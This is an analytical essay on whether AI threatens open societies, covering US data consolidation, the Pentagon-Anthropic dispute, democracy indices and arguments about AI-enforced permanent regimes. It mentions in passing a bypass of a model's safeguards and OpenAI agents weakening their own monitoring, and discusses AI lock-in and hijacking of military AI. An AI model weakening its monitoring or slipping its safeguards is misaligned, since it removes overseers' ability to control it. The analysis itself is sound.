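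AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt such theories, so the effect depends on the model's instructions. In a country with many independent assistants, if one gives a false answer, another is likely to contradict it. China blocks ChatGPT and requires domestic services to be approved before release. A Chinese user could still run an uncensored open model at home, but the students in Chen and Yang's study had free access to an uncensored internet and mostly ignored the political news on it.

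## How power could concentrate inside democracies

A free press and rival AI assistants protect people only if people can use courts, legislatures and elections to act on what they learn. An elected government can weaken these institutions without blocking any websites. Many of the steps are lawful, and judges may need a year or more to rule on the others. Weakening the institutions this way takes one or two terms of office, and it threatens people's private lives before it threatens their power to remove their rulers.

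### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to restrain the state. People have no protection from gangs, feuds and oppressive customs when the state is absent, or from the state itself when it is despotic. The corridor is the space between these extremes, where state and society check each other and both grow stronger. For example, if unions win a factory safety law, the government hires inspectors to enforce it, and the unions then have to organise well enough to monitor them.

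Mann had already distinguished a state's reach from its rulers' freedom to ignore society. *The Narrow Corridor* adds that reach can grow safely if society's power to restrain the state grows about as fast. An assessment of AI therefore has to compare its spread through tax offices and police stations with what judges, journalists and opposition parties gain from it over the same years.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They cite research that factory work strengthened the public against its rulers by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could let the state watch and control people far more closely.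 If it instead spread faster among individuals and companies than among governments, private actors could use it to build financial structures and false identities that officials cannot see through. The state would be unable to tax income hidden this way, and eventually unable to pay its judges.

There is no agreed scale for placing a country in the corridor, so nobody can say in advance whether a given tool will help the state or society more, and almost any outcome can seem to fit the theory afterwards. A country may also leave the corridor on both sides at once. For example, a state may be despotic towards undocumented migrants, because it can trace every one of them, yet absent for multinational companies it cannot tax.

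### From a tax audit to an election

Bullock and colleagues look for these effects in individual decisions, in the structure of agencies and in democratic processes. Their best example of an individual decision is the tax audit. The American tax authority uses software to start audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. These people are targeted because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to process, and Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could recognise harmless discrepancies and also handle the complicated returns of the rich, so the state would reach further and treat people more equally.

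The same ability could end leniency. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Legislators write many rules more strictly than they expect the police to enforce them. Bullock and colleagues fear that perfect enforcement would be oppressive, though they hope it would also expose bad laws and lead to their reform. Selective enforcement seems more dangerous, because a government that can detect every breach can choose which offenders to punish.

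In what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, software makes the decisions and few officials handle cases. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make such bureaucracies more common, perhaps until one system does the work of an entire agency by running many copies of itself. Very few people might then control that system.

A secret order is more likely to leak when more people have to know about it. As a rough illustration, suppose a minister secretly orders an agency to reject valid claims from one region, and each person who knows has a 1% chance of telling a journalist. If 500 caseworkers have to know, the chance that they all keep quiet is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. If the agency uses an automated system that five engineers can change, the chance is about 95%. Each engineer would need a 63% chance of talking for the order to be as likely to leak as it was with 500 caseworkers.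 However, an automated system can keep one record of every change, which an independent auditor could check more easily than the work of 500 caseworkers.

The example for democratic processes is the digital twin, a model of one citizen's preferences that could answer consultations or even vote on that person's behalf. Researchers have so far built only crude versions. Twins could give busy people a say on hundreds of questions that their representatives now settle. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin might be a reasonable proxy if it represented its owner accurately 99% of the time.

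The other 1% could still decide an election. Donald Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by 49.8% to 48.3%. If twins had wrongly switched the votes of 1% of voters from Trump to Kamala Harris, Harris would have led by 49.3% to 48.8%. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but whoever trained the twins could bias them toward one candidate. The operator might also learn how everyone voted, which would end the secret ballot.

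Much of this is conjecture about systems that do not exist yet, and governments may be slow to use even good ones. Bullock and colleagues describe a model that identified fake firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed the firms were fake, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

### Merging records and buying them

The United States is the best-documented recent case of an elected executive gathering power, and much of this began with government records. Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) write in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* that the consolidation of federal data started with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump created in January 2025, and moved on to agencies sharing data with the immigration enforcement agency, ICE. Schwartz and Trujillo, who write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation,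 a digital privacy campaign group, call the consolidation unlawful.

A federal judge found one merged data system unlawful. The system, called SAVE, originally checked immigrants' eligibility for federal benefits, one person at a time. In 2025 the government linked it to Social Security records, added citizens born in the United States and let states check whole voter lists at once. By April 2026 more than 60 million voters had gone through it, according to NHPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026). SAVE flagged 21,000 of them, or about one in 2,900, as potential noncitizens, including some citizens born abroad.

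According to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*, the administration argued that Congress had told agencies to break down "information silos", and that only a small number of naturalised voters might have inaccurate records. Noncitizen voting in federal elections is illegal, and states need to check their voter lists against other records to keep them accurate. But research and state reviews have found such voting to be extremely rare, so even a small error rate can mean that many of the people flagged as noncitizens are citizens.

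In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the new system broke the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies knew some of the citizenship data were unreliable. The judge also found that states were removing citizens from the voter rolls because of errors in the data. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling before the midterm elections, as the privacy group EPIC, one of the plaintiffs, announced in *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*. The Supreme Court has reportedly intervened since, so the ruling may not be final.

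The merger weakened private life for everyone in the database. It also weakened inclusion, because its errors affected naturalised citizens, and removal, because people who lose their voter registration cannot vote leaders out of office. None of this needed AI, since ordinary software can match Social Security numbers. AI matters more for what a government could do next. Almost every adult has made a mistake on some form, and an AI agent with access to merged tax, benefit and travel records could search any critic's file for one.

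Governments can also buy records, such as the user locations that phone apps pass on to data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had bought phone location data without first completing the required privacy reviews. The case for allowing such purchases is that police should be able to use what any advertiser can buy, but police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. The labour of making sense of billions of locations used to limit the police, and AI removes much of that labour.

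### Officials who object, and emergencies

Trump removed 18 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026*, an annual survey by an American research and advocacy group. The following month he fired the head of the office that protects whistleblowers, and in August he fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after the bureau published disappointing employment figures. The unit that investigates political corruption went from 36 career lawyers to two.

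Supporters of these dismissals argue that voters elect the president, and that officials the president cannot dismiss may block what they voted for. Popper made a similar complaint about Sweden's tax officials. The argument is reasonable for officials who make policy, but inspectors general mostly report waste and abuse, and voters need those reports to judge the president.

More than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025, by one estimate. In the past, a government that lost so many people would have struggled to deliver services, and the prospect of angry voters discouraged purges. If AI agents can process claims and answer letters, a government can purge staff with less disruption to services and less risk of angering voters. There is little evidence that agents had taken over this work on a large scale by the end of 2025, so for now the departures are a reason to watch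 what replaces the people who left.

A president can also concentrate power lawfully by declaring an emergency, which gives him extra authority under many statutes. Trump declared several emergencies and issued more than 220 executive orders in 2025, more than in his whole first term. He also sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles without the governor's consent, in response to clashes over immigration enforcement. He prepared to do the same in Chicago and Portland but gave up in December after losing in court. In other cases, however, Freedom House reports that the administration often persuaded the Supreme Court to leave its measures in force until a final ruling.

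### Command over AI companies

A government that wants to use AI against its citizens needs a supplier. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that vendors should not dictate how. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

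Two courts have disagreed about this. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Days before calling the company a supply risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic.

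On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different statute. The majority found that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might fail when needed. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. MeriTalk reported the ruling in *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

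Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The dispute is about whether it may also punish a company that refuses, and how much protection the word "lawful" gives. If agencies may buy location data without a warrant, using AI to build profiles of millions of people from those data may be lawful too. The Pentagon can fairly answer that elected legislators should close this gap, and that a company has no mandate to do so. That answer would be more convincing if Congress watched the executive more closely.

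In a separate episode in June, the government exercised control over the models themselves. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Officials also worried that military intelligence services in China and Russia could misuse such models.

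Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied. Critics complained that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a new safeguard. The company also agreed to work with officials on future model releases and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement. Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

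The government had a specific security reason for the restrictions, which lasted less than three weeks, so it is hard to call them an attack on the open society. Still, one department was able to block a product worldwide and set conditions for its return. A later government could use the same power against a company whose assistant gave unwelcome answers, and a company that needs approval for its next model may find it harder to refuse a request for surveillance.

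### Decline that did not need AI

The United States became measurably less democratic in 2025, but the timing and causes suggest that AI was mostly not responsible. Pew Research Center has compiled scores from three indices, including those of Freedom House and V-Dem, a Swedish institute that asks thousands of experts to rate countries.

| Index | 2006 | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
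| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 93 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 81 |
| V-Dem liberal democracy (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 8.22 | 8.05 | 7.92 | 7.85 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

The largest fall before 2025 came between 2015 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and V-Dem's score recovered somewhat in the years when generative AI arrived. In 2025, V-Dem's score fell by 24%, while Freedom House's fell by less than 4%. Freedom House still classes the country as free, but V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy.

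*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), found the steepest fall in Congress's ability to constrain the president, whose score dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest level in over a century. The report attributes this to a Republican-controlled Congress that gave up much of its control over spending and oversight. Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, almost all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The scores for elections did not change, but V-Dem rates elections only in years when they take place, so the 2025 scores describe the 2024 election.

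Freedom House deducted one point each for congressional dysfunction and executive overreach, for weaker safeguards against corruption, and for reprisals against political speech. AI could plausibly have contributed to the reprisals. The government increased its vetting of immigrants' social media and reportedly revoked hundreds of visas, and AI makes it easy to read so many posts. However, Freedom House attributes this deduction to the policy and does not mention AI.

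Experts who rate outcomes may overlook the software behind them, so the indices cannot rule out a role for AI. They do show that a democracy can decline a great deal in one year through party loyalty, dismissals and executive orders. Viktor Orbán took about four years to do comparable damage in Hungary, according to Nord and colleagues. Attributing the next decline to AI will require separating its effect from these older causes, perhaps by comparing agencies or states that adopted it at different times.

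### The case for a more powerful state

Some people think states will need much more power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home.

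He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no global body can make states cooperate, and some people will always want to do harm. If one person in ten million would use a home-made weapon of mass destruction, there would be about 800 such people among eight billion. Ordinary policing tolerates some failures, but police who stopped 99% of these people would still miss eight, and even one might be too many.

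Bostrom considered a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officials step in when something looks dangerous. He acknowledged that such a system could help tyrants, and he did not claim to know that there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. But he argued that if there is one, a society that refuses to develop any capacity for preventive policing may not survive.

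This is a serious argument because an open society has to survive before it can correct its errors. But it justifies universal surveillance only if nothing narrower would work. To stop home-made viruses, for example, governments could regulate the companies that make DNA to order, which would intrude on far fewer people. A system able to find eight people among eight billion would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to rule without consent. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument has to weigh the risk of a black ball against the risk that such a person would take control of the system, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. The June order against Fable 5 rested on a mild version of his reasoning and restricted a product without putting its users under surveillance.

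### Are companies the greater danger?

Other critics think the threat comes from companies rather than the state. A handful of unelected companies own the best models and hold intimate records of billions of people. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argued that firms which profit from predicting and shaping behaviour threaten democracy. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made a related point when he welcomed the September ruling, saying that no private company would now put its opinions into the chain of command. If a company can decide which military operations its model will support, voters lose some control over defence policy.

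Elon Musk's political activity in 2024 and 2025 supports this view. Musk reportedly spent more than $280 million backing Trump and his allies, then took charge of DOGE as it tried to seize control of agencies' databases and payment systems. He also threatened to fund challengers to members of Congress who opposed his priorities. But there are limits to what money can do, and a liberal candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court won even though Musk spent millions trying to defeat her.

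A president gave Musk his access to government records, so the case is also about state power. When companies and the American government clashed openly in 2026, the government could switch off a company's product, while the company could only sue. Companies cannot imprison their critics, and customers can usually leave. An open society may be in greater danger when companies and government stop opposing each other, because a firm that depends on officials for licences and contracts, and rewards them with campaign money, does not restrain them. Soros warned of such an alliance in 2018.

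### Whether the checks work

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. It prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties, using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction, or suspects in certain serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, although in urgent cases police may start first and apply within 24 hours.

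The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the category in which an abusive government would be most likely to place its systems. The Act does not ban searching recorded footage, but it classes this use as high-risk and requires users to seek approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

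In 2025, a new Hungarian law let police use facial recognition to identify people at forbidden gatherings, including Budapest's Pride march. Critics said the law broke the AI Act. A huge crowd still marched in June, and the police later announced they would not punish people for attending. The size of the crowd may have mattered more than the Act, since the Commission had taken no action by the time of the march. There is better evidence that the Act's ban discourages companies from openly selling forbidden products than that it would stop a determined government.

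Warrants make the police persuade a judge before they search, and they create a record. They work only where the law requires them, so purchased data are a large gap. Evidence from the FBI suggests that procedures weaker than a warrant can also matter, although the executive branch made the FBI's rules and can relax them. The FBI usually doesn't get a warrant before it searches a database of foreigners' communications that also contains messages from Americans. After it tightened its rules and changed its software, its searches for Americans fell from nearly three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, according to the director of national intelligence. A single hacking investigation accounted for much of the 2021 total, so the underlying fall was smaller, but still large.

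Engineers could also build AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would partly replace the refusals that might once have come from officials and soldiers. The Anthropic case is evidence that trained restrictions can bind a government customer, because the appeals court relied on Claude's refusals. But it also shows that this check is weak, since the government responded by excluding the supplier, and others will sell it a more obedient model. A rule that applied to every supplier would be harder to escape, but the executive would have to enforce it against itself.

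An AI system meant to refuse unlawful orders would also have to be able to identify them. In August 2025 the administration cancelled billions of dollars in foreign aid that Congress had approved. Opponents called this illegal, but the Supreme Court let it go ahead without deciding whether it was. An AI system that refused to process the cancellation would have overruled an elected president on a legal question the Court had left open. Refusal is a more promising check on flagrant crimes, such as firing on a peaceful crowd, than on legally disputed orders, which are how power in Washington has mostly grown.

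Bullock and colleagues favour privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an agency learn one fact without seeing a whole record. A state could, for instance, ask whether a registered voter is a citizen and receive only a yes or no, without anyone having to build a merged database. This would have protected privacy in the SAVE case, but the state would still have received wrong answers about voters whose records were out of date.

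Hardly any direct evidence supports Hadshar's proposal to give courts and legislatures AI as good as the executive's. The best argument for it is speed. According to MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database*, the government launched the expanded SAVE system on May 22, 2025, and a judge blocked the expansion exactly 13 months later. By then states had checked tens of millions of voters. With AI that could examine thousands of documents in a day, plaintiffs and judges might have reached the same result before any citizen lost a registration. The argument is weaker for Congress, which already had the power to summon officials and withhold money in 2025, but whose majority mostly chose not to use it. Better software would help members who already want to investigate a president of their own party, but it would not give the others a reason to.

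## Whether AI could make a regime permanent

The American decline of 2025 is still reversible, because Congress could start restraining the president and voters can replace its members as long as elections continue. Premise 4 of the argument about AI and open societies is that such a decline would become hard to reverse, and people who accept this premise differ widely on how long they think it would last.

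Some people who say AI could make a regime permanent mean only that regimes with AI will outlast comparable regimes without it, perhaps by ten or twenty years. Others mean that a regime will last for generations, even after all its founders have died. The most extreme claim is that a regime could last indefinitely. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defines stable totalitarianism in this sense, as a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia or even for ever.

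Regimes can last for generations without AI. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, China's has ruled since 1949, and the third generation of the Kim family governs North Korea. No regime has come close to lasting indefinitely, so the case that one could has to rest on argument. A study showing that surveillance adds five years to the life of the average autocracy would be evidence that AI can help regimes last longer, but almost no evidence that it could make one permanent.

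### How autocracies have ended

Autocratic rulers have lost power through coups by insiders, popular revolts, deaths that led to a change of course, defeat in war and negotiated transitions. One dataset records 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024, about three a year, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Revolts can be very sudden. In 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu lost power after a rally his own government had organised turned against him. That year Poland's communists negotiated partly free elections with the opposition and lost them.

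Removing a ruler may leave the regime in place, and the fall of a regime may only lead to another autocracy. *Autocratic Breakdown* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) separates these events. Its data cover 4,587 country-years and include every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. How each regime fell is recorded separately from what followed it, because only some breakdowns lead to democracy. A country can therefore stay closed for a century under a series of short-lived regimes.

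There is some evidence that digital tools help autocracies last, at least in the first sense. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported that autocracies which used more digital repression faced less protest and were more durable. But this correlation could arise even if the tools had no effect. Suppose every regime installs cameras in its tenth year and they have no effect. Regimes with cameras will still have lasted longer than those without, because any regime that fell sooner never installed them.

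Comparing regimes of the same age would remove that problem but leave others. A rich, well-organised regime can afford better software and would probably last longer even without it. In China, police buy more of the software after unrest, which creates the opposite bias, and Beraja and colleagues had to account for this. Digital repression also includes crude measures such as shutting down the internet, so even a sound estimate of its effect would not be an estimate of AI's effect.

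### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over long periods, small differences in *p* greatly change the chance of survival.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survive 25 years | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% |
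| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting a regime's yearly risk of collapse from 5% to 1% would usually be enough for it to outlive its founder, but would still leave it almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. To last that long, the risk would have to fall to a small fraction of 1% and stay there through every famine, war and succession.

A regime's risk of ending is also the sum of several separate risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a yearly risk of 5% consists of 2% from coups, 1% from revolt, 1% from succession, 0.5% from defeat in war and 0.5% from a negotiated transition. If AI eliminated coups and revolts, 2% would remain, and only 13% of such regimes would last a century. If AI eliminated everything except defeat, 61% would last a century but fewer than 1% would last a millennium. Even an excellent tool for stopping protests therefore doesn't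 make a regime permanent, because one of the other risks will eventually end it.

The risk of a regime falling is also unlikely to be the same every year. A regime might face a 0.1% risk in each ordinary year and two crises a century, each with a 20% chance of ending it. Its chance of lasting the century would be 58%, but an observer who had watched it for twenty calm years would have expected 90%.

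Claims of permanence are very hard to check. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a type of regime has a yearly risk of collapse below 0.1%, one would need to observe about 3,000 combined years of such regimes without a collapse. With twenty regimes, that would take 150 years. So anyone who claims today that AI could make a regime last for millennia has to explain how AI would prevent each of the ways regimes end.

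### Why totalitarian rulers failed to reproduce themselves

The economist Bryan Caplan considered whether totalitarianism could last in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), written before modern AI existed. The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, but he concluded that this was mostly luck rather than something inherent in totalitarianism.

Nazi Germany faced no serious internal opposition once Hitler was dictator, and only a crushing military defeat removed him. His generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so pressure from below did not force him into the war that destroyed him. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their systems became milder under successors who did not want to continue them. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let former victims back into the party, and Deng Xiaoping effectively privatised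 farming.

Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the common view that these systems changed because they had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In his view, the Soviet Politburo could have avoided the collapse of 1991 by considering only hardliners for the top job in 1985, when it chose Mikhail Gorbachev.

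The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan partly admits, because the fall of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as roughly one case. The coup of August 1991 also counts against the claim, because it failed when commanders disobeyed the hardliners. An earlier hardliner might have done better, since Gorbachev had been reforming the country for six years by then. Still, the coup suggests that a ruthless leader is not enough, and that the people below him must also believe in the system or at least fear it.

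If Caplan is right about succession, a technology that solves it would be more dangerous than one that only finds dissidents. In his summary of the chapter for Econlib (2005), he called anything that helps to solve the problem of succession the great technological danger.

AI might help a regime last by making successions less frequent. If a new leader takes over every twenty years and each has a 10% chance of being another Gorbachev, the regime has a 59% chance of getting through five successions without one. If medical advances let one ruler stay for the whole century, followed by a single succession, the chance rises to 90%. Some writers who worry about permanent regimes expect AI to speed up medical research enough to make such lifespans possible, but nobody has yet extended human life in this way.

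A party could also use AI to screen candidates by searching decades of records on every rising official for signs of private doubt. This is a more immediate possibility, but it has the same weakness as the search for dissidents, because ambitious officials would know about the records and hide their doubts. A loyal official can also change his mind after taking office, when nobody is left to screen him.

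In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train an AI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

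The example of copying Stalin has a flaw. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed because he did not trust them. A faithful copy of him would want power for itself and would know exactly what the other copies were capable of. To get copies that obeyed the original, engineers would have to change the personality they were copying. The regime's stability would then come from the obedience they added, so the argument has to be about whether machines can hold a fixed goal.

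### Goals kept by machines

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make a regime permanent. The paper counts a feature of society as locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply, whereas the term ordinarily means that a state of affairs persists. A society could therefore pass that point while it was still changing rapidly and holding elections, and recognise this only later.

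MacAskill summarises how a dominant power could use AGI to fix a constitution in place, whether liberal or tyrannical. Its engineers would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. They would then either put the AGI in charge or build every military and police machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning was unclear. They would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident or attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, officials or other machines could reload the original and check whether its successors still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to the Supreme Court being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

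An AI army that enforced a regime's existing rules, even against its leader's orders, would block several of the ways regimes end. The regime would not need human soldiers to put down a revolt, and conspirators could not win over a machine with promises of promotion. The army would not carry out a reforming leader's changes. If Moscow had had such a system in 1985, Gorbachev could have made speeches about openness, but he could not have released the satellite states, because enforcement of the old rules would no longer have depended on him.

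The plan requires reliable ways to give an AI a goal and verify that it has kept it, which engineers do not have. OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring in 2026 after misreading routine instructions. These methods may improve quickly, but better engineering may not fix a problem with the last step. The original AGI knows only the world it was trained in. If it is asked three hundred years later whether some new kind of mind counts as a citizen, it must either answer without understanding the new world or learn about that world first, which may change it. Checking the successor against the original catches crude drift, such as a police system that has begun taking bribes, but is less useful for questions the constitution never settled.

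Storing copies of the system protects it against destruction, but each copy also gives a thief or saboteur another place to attack. Automation leaves fewer people able to launch a coup, but makes it easier for those people to succeed. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that a country or company with a strong lead in hacking might take over or disable many military AI systems at once. She discusses this as a way to seize power, but a regime could also lose power this way, because drones running the same software might all change sides within hours, which a large human army rarely does.

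MacAskill thinks a regime could become permanent without having the means to last for ever at the start. A world government might make itself very likely to stay in power for ten years, then use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The idea is sound, but the regime's chance of lasting depends on the risk at each stage. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the regime has a 48% chance of surviving seven stages, which cover 1,270 years, and its chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero as the stages continue. For a regime to have a good chance of lasting for ever, the risk per stage has to keep falling. If it starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance of never failing is about 81%.

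So the argument works only if rulers improve at holding power faster than new threats appear. MacAskill offers historical examples of rulers who tried to entrench their beliefs. Some succeeded. A crusade in the thirteenth century killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Others failed quickly. Mary I burned Protestants, and within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. The Khmer Rouge lost power less than four years after taking it. These examples are good evidence that many rulers would use a tool for permanent control if they had one, but they don't show that such a tool is possible.

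A future dictator might not need fear or surveillance if he could design a population that sincerely approved of him. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be artificial, that their makers will choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. A country populated this way would be closed even if it held honest elections, because the ruler would have decided the result when he designed the voters. This would prevent revolt more completely than any other proposed method, but it is also the most distant possibility, and it would not change the preferences of the eight billion people already alive.

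### Isolation, war and world government

Neighbours can threaten even a regime that has solved succession. Caplan thinks that comparison with freer countries did more than anything else to undermine the faith of totalitarian elites. Senior officials travelled, and saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from seeing this by sealing itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow ideas, so it falls behind, and after a few generations its neighbours may be strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves.

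Goldstein and Salib reason similarly about moral beliefs. A visionary can retreat to the desert to avoid arguments against his convictions, but he may die there without followers. If he preaches in the town, he may be persuaded himself. Isolation preserves beliefs only if it does not do too much harm to the people who isolate themselves.

AI could help a sealed country keep up with the rest of the world. With capable AI researchers, it might invent for itself what it once had to copy, and its officials would not have to study abroad. But AI could also leave it further behind by speeding up progress everywhere else. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. A regime that fell three years behind would then be like an army from the 1990s facing one from the 2020s. Which effect is larger depends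 on whether the sealed country has enough chips, electricity and talent of its own, and small, poor countries do not.

Caplan's dilemma hardly applies to ordinary authoritarian regimes. He points out that many of them give their citizens a reasonable standard of living, so a trip abroad is only mildly demoralising, and the regimes can safely allow enough contact to keep up with other countries. As a result, authoritarianism has been quite durable. This matters for Soros's argument because it suggests that the closed society most likely to last for generations is one that trades, sends students abroad and leaves private life partly alone. Such a society would need much less help from AI than a totalitarian one.

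A totalitarian regime could escape the dilemma by having no neighbours. Under a world government, elites would have no better society to compare with their own, and stagnation would carry no military risk. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the great political danger. In 2008 he estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least as long (quoted in Econlib 2008). He called this guesswork, and no record of past cases could support a precise number. But even a much smaller chance would be serious if the result lasted that long.

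Caplan criticises the journalist Robert Wright, who had argued that people would lose little by letting international inspectors search a suspicious freezer for anthrax, and might save their lives. Caplan replies that Wright considers only the best case. A world government might also decay, leaving no free country to escape to or learn from. This worry applies to Bostrom's argument for global preventive policing, because an institution able to stop everybody from using a dangerous technology is the kind Caplan fears. An inspectorate with a narrow task and no army of its own would be less dangerous than a world state, but a large country could defy it more easily.

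### One dominant power, or several closed regimes

Even without a world government, one country could become so powerful that it had no serious rivals. The strongest version of the lock-in argument assumes something like this. Goldstein and Salib object that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin with a "dominant institution" that has "uncontested military and economic dominance" and plenty of AGI. No institution in history has met that description. Showing that such an institution could keep its goals for ever doesn't show that one will arise, which depends more on politics than on engineering.

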